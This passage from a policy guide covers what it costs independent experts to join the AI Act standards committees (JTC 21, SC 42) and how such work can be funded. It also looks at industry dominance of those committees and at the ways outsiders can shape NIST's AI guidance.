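| Working group meetings online | 12 days at €500 | €6,000 |
| Reading drafts and writing comments | 20 days at €500 | €10,000 |
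| Two meetings abroad | 10 days at €500 | €5,000 |
| Fares and hotels | Two trips at €1,500 | €3,000 |
| National committee fee | One committee | €1,000 |
| Published standards | A few documents | €500 |
| Total | 50 days | €29,500 |

If her bank supports the work, it pays the whole €29,500 and she earns her normal salary. If she is independent, she spends €4,500 of her own money and gives up €25,000 she could have earned from clients. A participant who can't find paying clients for those 50 days loses less income, but still has to cover living expenses.

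The expert's time makes up 85% of the total cost, so cheap flights or free standards wouldn't reduce it much. The total would still be €28,500 at a national body that charges no fee. It would be €54,500 for an expert who becomes an editor or convenor and works 100 days.

### Who might pay, and why

| Payer | What the payer usually gets | What the money can support |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Early knowledge of future requirements and some say in them | Full-time work at some large companies, part-time elsewhere |
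| Consultancy or its client | The same, plus a reputation that attracts business | Full-time work while the contracts last |
| Government or research funder | Technical advice, or wider use of research results | Full-time work for some officials, part-time for most researchers |
| StandICT.eu | More European experts in standards work, and a public record of what they did | Occasional or part-time work |
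| EU support for stakeholder organisations | A voice for consumers, workers, small firms and the environment | Full-time work for a small number of staff |
| Philanthropic foundation | Progress on an aim the foundation has chosen | Full-time work until the grant ends |
| The expert's savings | No outside payer | Occasional work, or a short full-time period |

### Employers and consultancies

An employer can pay for an expert to take part without a separate grant or contract. Usually a manager must agree to release the expert's time, and the manager can withdraw that agreement when the company is busy or cuts costs. An expert who wants to do standards work for years should ask for a written commitment to a fixed number of days and a travel budget.

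A company that pays for an expert to take part learns what a law is likely to require before its competitors do. Draft standards are confidential, and ETUC's newsletter tells readers who want details to ask their national standards body. Knowing this early could easily be worth €29,500 to a company planning a high-risk product. It is worth less to a small firm with one product and no staff to spare, which is one reason large companies hold so many seats.

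Even large companies would like help with the cost. Orgalim, a federation of European technology industries, has asked for tax incentives for companies that take part and for funding for small firms. Orgalim is lobbying for its members, but its request suggests that employers see experts' time as a real expense.

A consultancy can pay for an expert's time out of its own funds, hoping to win clients who need help with the finished standard, or it can charge a client for the time. At €500 a day, a full-time consultant working about 220 days a year would cost a client €110,000. Most clients probably need far less, so the consultant would have to work for several, whose interests may conflict.

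### Governments and research grants

Governments pay some participants as officials. The Commission, for example, had registered seven of its staff as observers in JTC 21 when it replied to the Ombudsman's inquiry. They attend meetings and explain the AI Act, but can't vote and don't draft the standards. This can be a full-time job for someone mainly interested in whether a text meets the law.

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had decided to use its own staff to assess the AI Act standards, with support from its Joint Research Centre. Working as an outside HAS consultant to the Commission therefore doesn't appear to be a source of income for experts on these standards.

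A university researcher can sometimes include standards work in a grant application. The funder may want a new test method to reach industry, and a standard is one way to get it there. Budgeting for meetings and travel from the start helps, because the project often ends before the standard is finished. A three-year grant that starts with research may leave only a year for committee work. Universities give little credit for this work, so a grant may pay for the researcher's time without helping their career.

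### StandICT.eu fellowships

StandICT.eu is the clearest source of public money for an individual in Europe. Its current programme has €4.2 million for fellowships over 36 months, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. There are two kinds of grant for experts, described in StandICT.eu's *Open Calls fellowship programme*:

- **Long-term:** up to €10,000 for as much as nine months of sustained work, such as convening a working group.
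- **Short-term:** up to €5,000 for as much as three months on a specific task, such as commenting on a draft.

One person can win several grants, totalling up to €50,000 over the programme's three years. Applicants must live in an EU country or a country associated with the EU's research programme, know their subject well and have experience developing standards. Nine British residents won grants in the spring 2026 round, so the engineer in Leeds could apply, but she should build up some experience on BSI's committee first.

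About half of applications for StandICT.eu fellowships succeed. The first round funded 75 of 165 applications and the second funded 78 of 143, according to StandICT.eu's *Open Call 1* and *Open Call 2*. The average grant across the two rounds was about €8,700. The second round gave priority to the AI Act standards, and 34 of its 78 fellowships were for AI.

Newcomers to the programme won nearly half of the second round's grants. Small and medium-sized firms supplied 32% of the fellows, universities and research bodies 23%, and large enterprises only 4%. About a quarter of the fellows chaired or convened a group. According to StandICT.eu, the programme has supported Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, who convenes JTC 21's cybersecurity working group. It has also funded a representative of DIN's consumer council to work on consumer protection in AI standards.

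The table applies the largest suitable grant to the engineer's budget, assuming she works independently. The first row leaves out the working group and travel.

| Her role | Days a year | Cost | Grant | Cost she still bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National committee member | 8 | €5,500 | €5,000 | €500 |
| Active working group expert | 50 | €29,500 | €10,000 | €19,500 |
| Editor or convenor | 100 | €54,500 | €10,000 | €44,500 |

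In the second case, the grant covers her €4,500 in expenses and leaves €110 for each day of work. Even if she reached the €50,000 limit, she would average €16,667 a year, about 15% of the €110,000 she would earn working full-time at her daily rate.

The fourth round is due to close in December 2026. The last two run from February to April and from June to August 2027. Unless the EU funds another programme, new fellowships will stop before the AI Act's high-risk requirements start to apply in December 2027. Until September 2028, organisers of standards meetings in Europe can apply separately for up to €50,000, which could bring some meetings closer to home for European experts.

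### EU support for consumers, workers, small firms and the environment

*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) lets the European Union finance organisations that represent groups with little money for standards work. These organisations include ETUC for workers, ANEC for consumers, Small Business Standards for small firms, and ECOS, a coalition of environmental groups. The money can pay for running costs, technical advice and experts' participation in European and international committees.

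The regulation fixes no amount per expert, and individuals can't apply. To qualify, an organisation must be non-profit and have a mandate from national organisations in at least two-thirds of EU countries, which a new AI safety institute would find very hard to get. An AI specialist who wants this support should look for a job or contract with one of the existing organisations, and would then have to argue for its members' interests. For example, someone concerned about catastrophic risk might agree with a trade union about outside testing but have to spend much of her time on worker monitoring.

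This support may change soon, because the Commission's October 2026 proposal would replace the 2012 regulation. That regulation is the current legal basis for financing European standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). The small-business organisations fear that the proposal would limit their role to standards that support EU laws. This limit could make it harder for them to send experts to SC 42. On 3 December, in Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), they called for stronger representation of small firms.

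### Foundations and savings

A foundation can pay an independent expert directly or give money to a non-profit that employs one. The two sides negotiate the amount and conditions, so there is no standard rate to budget for. A grant of €220,000 would pay for two years of full-time work at the engineer's daily rate, not including travel. Two years may not be long enough to finish a standard, so the expert should ask early whether the foundation will renew the grant.

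For a safety-minded expert, a foundation grant is probably the best way to work full-time on a subject that no company wants to pay for. But a foundation has its own interests. If it funds her to secure a requirement for outside testing, it may judge her by whether the testing stays mandatory in the final text, which would make it harder for her to accept a sensible compromise. A grant for regular participation and good technical work would give her more room to negotiate.

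If she used her own savings, she wouldn't depend on a funder, but the money would run out. Savings of €15,000 would cover her €4,500 in yearly expenses for just over three years if she had other income to live on. If she also had to replace the €25,000 a year in lost income, they would last about six months.

### What experts have to disclose

An expert's affiliation is often visible to the rest of the committee but not to the public. JTC 21 shares its participant lists only with participants. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission gave data protection and copyright as reasons for restricting the minutes. When Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, asked for the experts' affiliations, the responsible Commission department replied that it held no documents showing them.

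The Public.Resource.Org judgment doesn't settle the matter. The European Ombudsman points out that the Court ruled on finished standards and took no position on lists of participants or minutes of meetings.

Disclosure also depends on the source of the money. StandICT.eu publishes profiles of its fellows after they finish their work, so anyone can see that they had public funding. The stakeholder organisations openly represent a particular group. An employee's affiliation shows who probably pays for her time, if people can see the list of participants. It is hardest to tell who is paying for a consultant, because the name of the consultant's firm doesn't reveal the client. AFNOR's committees have to record both the firm and the client, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants the Commission to make sure that consultants disclose their clients publicly. A foundation's grant to an independent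 expert can be just as hard to see.

The October 2026 proposal would require standards bodies to publish a list of all the stakeholders who helped develop each standard, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an article from the Greek open technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ. That would make it much easier to see which companies were involved. But if the list names only the participants, a consultant could appear on it without the client who paid for the work.

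## Why industry dominates the committees and what follows

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so outsiders have to find another way to count how many work for industry. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and added people whom other members' posts or conference pages described as taking part. They also interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards, several of them anonymously.

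### Who holds the seats

Of the 143 people the search found, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, which together make up 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. The remaining 29 fit none of these groups. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies. Most of those companies had only one person in the sample, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

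Industry had a majority in the sample only if consultants are counted as industry. Corporations alone made up 38%, and Corporate Europe Observatory could not tell whom the consultants were working for. It also doesn't explain how it classified people with several affiliations, such as JTC 21's chair at the time.

The sample was incomplete too. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200 and accepts that most participants came from industry. If there were exactly 200, the share for corporations and consultancies could range from 39%, if the 57 people missing from the sample all worked outside industry, to 68%, if they all worked in industry.

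A year later the European Commission gave a very different picture, saying that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had sent to members in March 2025. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how many people replied or who counted as independent.

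The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. If the 24 consultants in the LinkedIn sample had called themselves independent, 62% of that sample would have fallen outside the corporate group. Self-employed consultants can honestly call themselves independent and still have a large AI company as a client.

Some national bodies publish the membership of their AI committees. The table compares Corporate Europe Observatory's counts for three of these bodies with its JTC 21 sample.

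| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, with consultancies | 16% | 9% |
| AFNOR (France) | Not stated | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| BSI (Britain) | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 52 | 58% | Not stated | Fewer organisations than Philips had branches |

Civil society is weakest in the national committees, which control the votes.

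There is no comparable count for SC 42. The closest figures come from a 2004 study of ISO as a whole, in which industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%. A few people who worked in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that SC 42 was made up almost entirely of large technology companies, but this was only their impression of a very large committee.

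### Posts, drafts and votes

Industry's share of the seats carries over to the leadership posts more in some committees than in others. In January 2025, SC 42's chair worked for Huawei's research arm, and its working group convenors included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA. JTC 21's posts are more mixed. According to the European Commission, Small Business Standards convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and James Davenport, a professor at the University of Bath, convenes Working Group 3. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport asks for more people to help with dataset governance, so a university researcher with that background could expect to be welcome.

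Company employees also lead some national delegations. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three, including Ireland's. A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee has agreed, but can choose how firmly to argue for it.

Nobody has published a count of who writes the comments and the replacement text. The nearest evidence is a list of seven ISO/IEC standards relevant to JTC 21's work, six of which had editors from companies. A member of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people there kept track of the work and at most five wrote standards. If other committees are similar, the employers of the few people who write the standards matter more than the employers of the membership as a whole.

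A multinational's main advantage in voting is that it can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made much the same point and turned out to have the same line manager. In a working group, this can look like broad agreement. A ballot is harder to influence because the company has to win over each national committee separately. To defeat a requested European standard, it would need several of the largest countries on its side.

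### Why companies take most of the seats

An active seat costs tens of thousands of euros a year, mostly for the time it takes, and a large company can pay for it out of its normal budget. Christine Galvagna's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, looks at what this means for civil society. She interviewed seven people with experience of standards work and held a workshop for organisations that had none. The sample is small, partly because she had trouble finding out who was on JTC 21.

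Philippe Saint-Aubin, an interviewee who represented ETUC, estimated that each standard takes two to ten hours a month, with the most work coming when the group answers comments. Someone following ten drafts at that stage would need 100 hours a month, well over half of a full-time job. In a small survey of civil society organisations outside JTC 21, most were certain they couldn't spare the time.

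Companies also have more at stake. A single requirement can force a manufacturer to redesign a product, so it has reason to send someone. The public may benefit more in total, but that benefit is spread over millions of people who will never hear of the standard. Even specialist groups can be hard to interest. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, the consumer body, asked 15 organisations working on AI policy how to reword the AI Act's vague requirements and got no replies, a problem that lower fees would not have solved.

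Companies already employ people who build and test AI systems, and many have written internal AI policies. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an open call for contributions. A company can send in its existing policy, while a charity would have to write something from scratch. If the group starts from the company's text, complying with the standard will cost that company less.

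Access rules favour organisations with offices in many countries. To become a liaison organisation in JTC 21, a group needed members in at least four countries, all of them organisations or businesses. Fewer than a quarter of the groups that Galvagna surveyed met this condition, and none met the stricter one for EU funding. Joining a national committee is easier, but some of ANEC's national counterparts lost their standing on committees for missing meetings. In the European Commission's *Workstream 3 NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), eight of 14 member states reported having no office or contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part.

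Confidentiality makes it harder for newcomers to prepare and for outsiders to see whom they would be working with. One non-profit participant waited nine months for access to documents and felt unable even to discuss who was on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct as forbidding members to reveal one another's identity or affiliation, but the fuller wording quoted by the European Commission applies to information that isn't in the official minutes and allows disclosure with consent. Experts who read the code carefully may find they can say more than their colleagues think.

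### Theories of capture

Economists call it "capture" when rules come to serve the companies they should restrain. George Stigler's classic 1971 account explains it by the same difference in stakes, which leads companies to organise while the public doesn't. Standards committees are more exposed to capture than most regulators because the companies write the standards themselves.

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), their book on private international rule-making, Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli examined which companies win. They surveyed American and European companies about international standards and concluded that, as well as money and technical skill, a company needed early notice of a project and a national system that could turn its wishes into a single national position. European countries, with one main standards body each, did this better than the United States, where many standards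 organisations compete. European companies therefore tended to have more influence in ISO and the IEC than American ones.

In AI standards, large American companies have partly overcome that disadvantage. Through their European branches, they can use the same national bodies that Büthe and Mattli thought gave European companies an edge. A small American company can't do this, and neither can most European ones outside their home country.

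### Has industry changed what the standards contain?

The clearest examples come from outside AI. Giovannini told Galvagna about an international standard that limited how hot the surfaces of household appliances could get. ANEC had collected evidence from specialists at burns hospitals that the existing limits were unsafe, but the industry representatives kept them, Giovannini believed, because of the cost of thicker or different materials. In another case, representatives of five large lift manufacturers made up most of the drafting group and set the contrast between lift buttons and the surrounding panel too low for people with poor sight. The European Commission then declined to cite the standard.

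Both accounts come from one side of the dispute, but each links a specific provision to a specific commercial interest. The evidence on AI is weaker. The best-documented dispute is over ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard that the Commission later found unsuitable for the AI Act. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to use it. A Microsoft employee had edited it in SC 42 and was also the JTC 21 editor for the subject. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and writing new material where necessary. The argument took up more than a year.

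So the companies didn't get the standard they wanted, though they may have kept parts of its text. They also had an ordinary reason to want it, since a company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 saves money if the European rules are the same. Some interviewees suspected that companies delayed JTC 21 to keep the work at ISO, but they offered no documents to support this, and the committee had other reasons to be slow.

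ISO's definition of risk caused a similar dispute. It would have let a company weigh risks to people's rights against its own opportunities and profit. An expert who worked in both committees said nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition before it came up in JTC 21. That suggests an unbalanced membership can overlook a problem even when nobody is lobbying. ISO and the IEC expect their standards in general to use this definition, so AI companies probably had little to do with its wording.

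The most serious allegation is that lobbying by technology companies kept many SC 42 clauses as recommendations rather than requirements. If true, it would show that a committee's composition affects how strict its standards are. But its only source is one anonymous expert, and neither Corporate Europe Observatory nor Galvagna traces an AI clause from a company's comment to the published wording. For AI, the evidence shows that companies are present, hold the editing posts and would gain from weaker text, but it doesn't show that they weakened any particular clause.

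Standards may also be vague because committee members think lawmakers should make some of the decisions. Experts from both industry and civil society told Galvagna that JTC 21 avoided setting limits on risks to fundamental rights for this reason. Davenport gave the example of software that shortlists job applicants. The list could contain equal numbers of men and women, or match the proportions among the applicants. No British or EU law said which, and he didn't think a standards committee should decide. A committee with twice as many civil society members might have written equally vague standards.

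The amount of text a group gets into a standard is a poor measure of its influence. ETUC commented on a 60-page standard, and its suggestions appeared in a single footnote. ANEC worked on another standard for six years and changed one line. But David Filip, who worked on standards strategy for Huawei in Ireland and convened SC 42's group on trustworthiness, said that even industry experts were lucky to see one to three lines of their own in a finished document.

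Civil society members have changed some texts. Koene, who works for the consultancy Ernst & Young and chaired an IEEE group on algorithmic bias, said that people without a computing background had the idea for annexes on cultural differences and on how different legal systems treat bias. People with social science training also led efforts to identify who a system might affect. Filip said that Saint-Aubin had shaped his group's work plan by drawing attention to employment. These additions are useful, but none limits what a company may do.

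### The case for industry's role

The European Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications requires industrial experience, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. This is a strong argument. An academic might propose a test that needs thousands of labelled images of a rare accident, and a company that builds such systems could point out that the images don't exist. Without that advice, the committee might publish a requirement that nobody can meet.

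Companies also disagree with one another. DEKRA, a testing company with two people in the LinkedIn sample, earns money when a standard requires outside tests, while developers have to pay for them. A hospital supplier that buys AI components wants detailed documentation that the component maker may prefer to keep private. Counts by employer don't show these differences or individuals' views. The engineer in Leeds would count as industry because she works for a bank, even if she joined BSI's committee to argue for stricter tests.

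This protection is weakest when most companies want the same thing, and even competing developers can agree that a test should be optional. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants preferred standards on best practice to enforceable requirements.

Consensus rules give minorities some power in a working group, and civil society members of JTC 21 said they were using it to improve the protection of fundamental rights. This power shrinks once the text leaves the group. The organisations that represent consumers and workers cannot vote on the text, and Giovannini found that influencing a vote was harder than influencing the content. ANEC can appeal against a decision, but appeals take so much work that it makes fewer than it would like.

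In Europe, the Commission can also refuse to cite a weak standard, as it did with the lift buttons. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI Act standards and found problems with their scope and level of detail. The European Parliament or a member state can still object after the Commission cites a standard. These checks apply only to harmonised standards, so companies can use an SC 42 text around the world that no public authority has approved. Where the AI Act sets no figure, as with accuracy, the Commission has no fixed benchmark for judging the committee's choice.

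### Balance rules

A balance rule limits how many seats one kind of interest can hold. ANSI's traditional test is that no single category should have a majority on the body that approves an American standard, or more than a third if the standard concerns safety. If JTC 21 applied this test to the 143 people in the LinkedIn sample and treated corporations and consultancies as one category, it would need to add 13 people from outside industry to end that category's majority, or 91 to reach the one-third limit.

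The result depends heavily on the categories. ANSI normally separates producers from users, so a group of ten AI developers, ten banks that use AI and ten academics would pass even the stricter test, although two-thirds of its members would come from business. Even if the membership is balanced, the drafting group may not be if only five people do the writing. JTC 21 has no such limit, so the effect of one there is untested. A limit would probably make more difference in the national committees, because they decide how each country votes.

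Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission to introduce rules like those for its own expert groups, which cover balance, conflicts of interest and transparency. The Commission refused, arguing that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that the same requirement would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy the conflict rule, but it doesn't justify rejecting balanced membership or public affiliations. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

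### Reserved seats

The four stakeholder organisations that the EU funds already have a guaranteed place in European standards work, but not all of them take an active part in the work on AI. Together they receive an average of about €4.2 million a year in EU grants for standards on all subjects. The European Commission reports that they have become more active in technical committees as their funding has grown. In JTC 21, two of them have gained leadership posts, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS, the environmental coalition, mostly monitors the AI work.

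The reserved places also don't match the subjects the AI Act covers. A standard for AI in schools has a reserved place for environmental groups but none for students. Galvagna proposed adding organisations that work on subjects such as privacy, education and elections. ETUC has asked for a revision of the law to strengthen the inclusion of groups such as trade unions. More places would help most if they came with money for staff and access to SC 42, where the existing organisations have no automatic right to take part.

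JTC 21's inclusiveness task group has tried to make standards work more inclusive without changing the law. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) describes the group's plan to give working groups indicators for measuring their own progress. The group has also proposed further measures in response to its questionnaire, but these and the questionnaire results are on the internal platform.

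### Open drafts

The public enquiry already lets outsiders comment on a European draft, but Galvagna found that they seemed to do so rarely. The enquiry also comes late, when the group has settled the structure of the text and has less time to reconsider it.

The IETF's open drafts and mailing lists give some idea of what earlier access would do. Companies still became more prominent there, but Simcoe was able to use the open records to estimate how much their involvement slowed the work. Nobody outside JTC 21 can do a similar study of AI standards.

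In November 2026, the European Ombudsman responded to Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint about this secrecy by asking for more openness. But she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission properly reviews the substance of standards before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

In October 2026 the Commission proposed making standards bodies name the stakeholders behind each standard, which would allow a much better count than a LinkedIn search. To find out whether companies had weakened a particular clause, researchers would also need each draft, the comments on it and the names of the organisations that commented.

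## How to contribute to NIST's AI guidance

NIST publishes much of what JTC 21 keeps confidential. When it began work on its AI Risk Management Framework, it told contributors that it would post their comments unedited. Anyone can therefore compare a company's or researcher's requests with the next draft.

NIST's staff write the text, decide which comments to accept and choose when to publish, and no outside body votes on the result. An expert needs to persuade the staff, but doesn't need a nomination or support from other countries. She also has no formal way to hold up a bad clause. NIST described the framework's development as "consensus-driven", but this meant several rounds of consultation, without a rule like ISO's on sustained opposition. Most of the resulting documents are voluntary guidance.

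Two parts of NIST do most of this work. The Information Technology Laboratory produced the framework and prepares material for formal standards. The smaller Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models and writes guidance on testing them. When the center was renamed, the Commerce Department called it industry's "primary point of contact" in government, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

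In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and newer NIST documents use "SI" where older ones use "AI".

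### Routes for outsiders

The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Route | Who can use it | Cost and time | What the contributor can see or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Anyone | Free; one or two days | Sees NIST's questions; can influence the scope |
| Comment on a draft | Anyone | Free; two or three days | Sees the whole draft; can propose wording |
| Workshop or listening session | Participants, or organisations that offer to host | Time and any travel; one to three days | Hears staff and other participants; can raise problems |
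| AI consortium | Organisations, including foreign ones | Staff time and technical resources; months or years | Sees the full list of activities; helps develop methods |
| Guest researcher post | Researchers whom a NIST group agrees to host | Home employer or a grant usually pays; months or years | Works with staff on a shared project |
| Staff job | Usually US citizens | Salaried; usually full-time | Sees internal drafts; can write the text |

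Before NIST starts writing a document, it publishes a list of questions called a request for information. This is the best time to argue about what the document should cover, because nobody is committed to a structure yet. Later comments can be more precise, but they have to fit the draft.

Neither route requires membership or American residence. For example, researchers at the University of Cambridge commented on an early paper for the framework in CSER's *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*. NIST is also flexible about the form of comments. For a 2025 outline on testing, it accepted marked-up documents, bulleted lists and letters (NIST, 2025).

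The engineer in Leeds could therefore send NIST a comment without going through BSI. If she spent three days on it, it would cost €1,500 at her usual rate, about a twentieth of her budget for a year of active work in JTC 21. Her comment would become public, so she should remove anything confidential and check whether her bank needs to approve it.

Workshops let contributors hear objections before they write. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, joined discussions at one of the framework's workshops and then sent written comments on the draft. Workshops can also supply a document's content. NIST says that NIST AI 800-4, on monitoring AI after deployment, organises findings from practitioner workshops and a literature review.

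### The AI consortium

NIST set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2023 to work with outside organisations on guidelines and ways of measuring AI. NIST received more than 600 letters of interest, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), and the consortium brought together more than 280 organisations.

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed its consortium the NIST AI Consortium, added innovation and adoption to its aims, and invited new members. FedScoop described this as part of a continuing move away from safety. But some safety work remains, as one of the six task groups restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security, and others cover test methods, risk assessment and the weaknesses of language models. NIST expected activities to resume in earnest in August.

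To apply, an organisation sends a short letter describing its role, its expertise and the data, models or services it would contribute. NIST accepts letters at any time, expects to review them about twice a year and selects members on a first-come, first-served basis. Its instructions list no membership fee, but members may have to provide staff time, technical infrastructure or meeting space.

New members sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research with a federal laboratory. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* sets out two conditions that could cause trouble for a small safety organisation:

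- The agreement must name everyone who contributes, even informally or for a short time. A member can't ask an outside specialist for an afternoon's help without amending it.
- Members may describe their participation only in wording that NIST has fixed. They may also repost NIST's announcements, and they have to send NIST the text of a planned opinion article for clearance.

The second condition would matter most to a group that wants to criticise NIST's work in public. Such a group should ask what the restriction covers before it signs. Individuals can't join, so an independent researcher would need an organisation to include her in its agreement.

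An organisation can also get a research agreement outside the consortium, as the non-profit OpenMined did with the centre. A small group with one useful testing tool may do better with a separate agreement than as one of several hundred consortium members.

### Guest researchers and staff

Guest researchers work with a NIST group without becoming federal employees. They usually arrange this by finding a staff member whose project fits their work and asking whether the group can host them. NIST doesn't necessarily pay them, so the role suits university researchers who have a salary or grant. They can help develop the method behind a document, but NIST decides what to publish.

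NIST staff have the most say over the text. They read every comment, resolve conflicts between comments and write the next version. But they have to follow the agency's priorities, and managers can overrule them.

Jobs at NIST depend on its budget. The agency reported in 2025 that it had lost about 420 employees. The administration's budget request for 2027 would pay for 34 new AI posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The request doesn't guarantee that NIST can fill them, so an applicant should look for a vacancy before making plans.

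### How NIST wrote the AI Risk Management Framework

The framework took 18 months from the first public questions to publication:

- **29 July 2021:** NIST publishes a request for information, with answers due on 19 August. It later extends the deadline to 15 September, NIST notes.
- **October 2021:** NIST holds a workshop.
- **December 2021:** A concept paper draws on the answers and the workshop, and NIST asks for comments on it.
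- **March 2022:** The initial draft appears, with comments due by 29 April.
- **18 August 2022:** NIST publishes the second draft for comment.
- **26 January 2023:** NIST releases the final framework.

So an outsider had four chances to write to NIST. NIST counted about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts, from more than 240 organisations. Even if each set contained only five points, the staff would have had 2,000 to consider, so suggesting replacement wording is as useful here as in a working group.

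NIST also asked for comments on whether the initial draft of the framework covered AI risks specifically enough for different uses and was flexible enough to keep up with the technology, according to Inside Privacy (2022). A comment that answered one of those questions gave the staff information they wanted.

Safety researchers took part from the start. Englander and Wang (2021) urged NIST to approach AI safety researchers instead of waiting for them to respond. That was sensible advice for the first round, because the people NIST meets early can influence the scope of the guidance as well as its wording.

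### Following one comment through the drafts

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies, wanted the framework to cover in more detail what happens after a company deploys an AI system. It asked NIST to illustrate the later stages, including retirement, because some risks emerge slowly and shutting a system down can create others.

ITI made this request in its responses to the concept paper and the initial draft. In the latter, it thanked NIST for considering its earlier feedback but acknowledged that it was repeating several recommendations. ITI still thought the text fell short when it commented on the second draft, and it raised the point about later stages again.

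The final framework partly meets the request. It calls for organisations to have procedures for taking AI systems out of service safely and to plan for monitoring and incident response after deployment. But its life cycle diagram has no separate retirement stage.

This match doesn't prove that ITI's comment led to any of the text. Other people may have asked for the same thing, or NIST's staff may have already intended to cover it. An earlier draft may also have contained the idea in different words. ITI referred NIST to a life cycle table in an ISO/IEC risk standard, which the staff could have consulted without prompting.

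Distinctive wording would be better evidence of a comment's influence. Amazon Web Services proposed a replacement for the second paragraph of section 1.1 so that the framework would recognise that AI can do good if companies control it properly. The final framework begins with AI's benefits, but many commenters could have wanted that. The case for influence would be much stronger if the next draft had introduced an unusual phrase found in only one commenter's submission, and stronger still if NIST had explained the change.

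An expert who has to report results to a funder should keep each draft and note what changed after her comment. She can then report that NIST adopted a position she argued for, without claiming sole credit.

### Zero drafts

In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it prepares with public input and then offers to a standards body. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* describes the project as explicitly meant to feed into formal standards development.

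NIST first asks which topics deserve attention. For each one it chooses, it publishes an outline or concept paper, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it. It then submits the result as a proposal for a new standard. The pilot covers two topics:

- **Documentation:** which facts about models and datasets an organisation should publish. The full draft came out in July 2026, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) gives 16 September as the deadline for comments.
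- **Testing:** a general framework for evaluating AI systems and checking that they meet their requirements. It won't focus on particular test methods. NIST published an outline in 2025 and considered comments received by 12 September of that year for the first full draft.

The pilot gives people outside the standards bodies a way to influence a first draft. For example, an expert could ask NIST to add an entry for the results of dangerous-capability tests to the documentation template. If NIST agreed, the working group would start from a draft that already included that entry.

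The group could still remove it, and NIST expects zero drafts to change during the formal process. A draft sent to SC 42 would also need the usual approval for a new project. A contributor who cares about a clause should therefore try to join the committee that receives the draft, or find an ally who is already a member.

The project is supposed to speed up standards work, but it has yet to show that it does. Its first full draft took 16 months, and formal drafting takes additional time. The work may be worthwhile if the draft settles arguments that would otherwise delay a committee, but that will be clear only after a standards body takes up one of the project's drafts.

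### AI agents and tests for dangerous capabilities

In early 2026 the centre started an initiative on AI agents, systems that can act on their own. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, it aims for secure agents that work across different systems and that people can adopt with confidence. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three kinds of work: helping industry develop standards and helping the United States lead in international bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agents' security and identity.

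If an AI agent moves money from a customer's account, the bank needs to know which agent acted and who authorised it. An expert who works on access control could help answer this identity question without knowing how to train a model.

The first deadlines came quickly. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), comments on agent security were due on 9 March, submissions for listening sessions on 20 March and comments on an identity paper on 2 April. Subscribing to NIST's email updates helps people take part in later rounds, because a month can be too short to find a consultation, write a response and get an employer's approval.

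People worried about severe harm can now contribute more directly by commenting on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft the centre published on 24 November 2026. "Uplift" usually means how much better people perform a task, such as planning a biological attack, with AI than without it. Comments are open until 22 February 2027. Researchers who have run such studies could comment on the choice of participants, the control group or the number of people needed to detect a difference, for example.

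### Money, leadership and political direction

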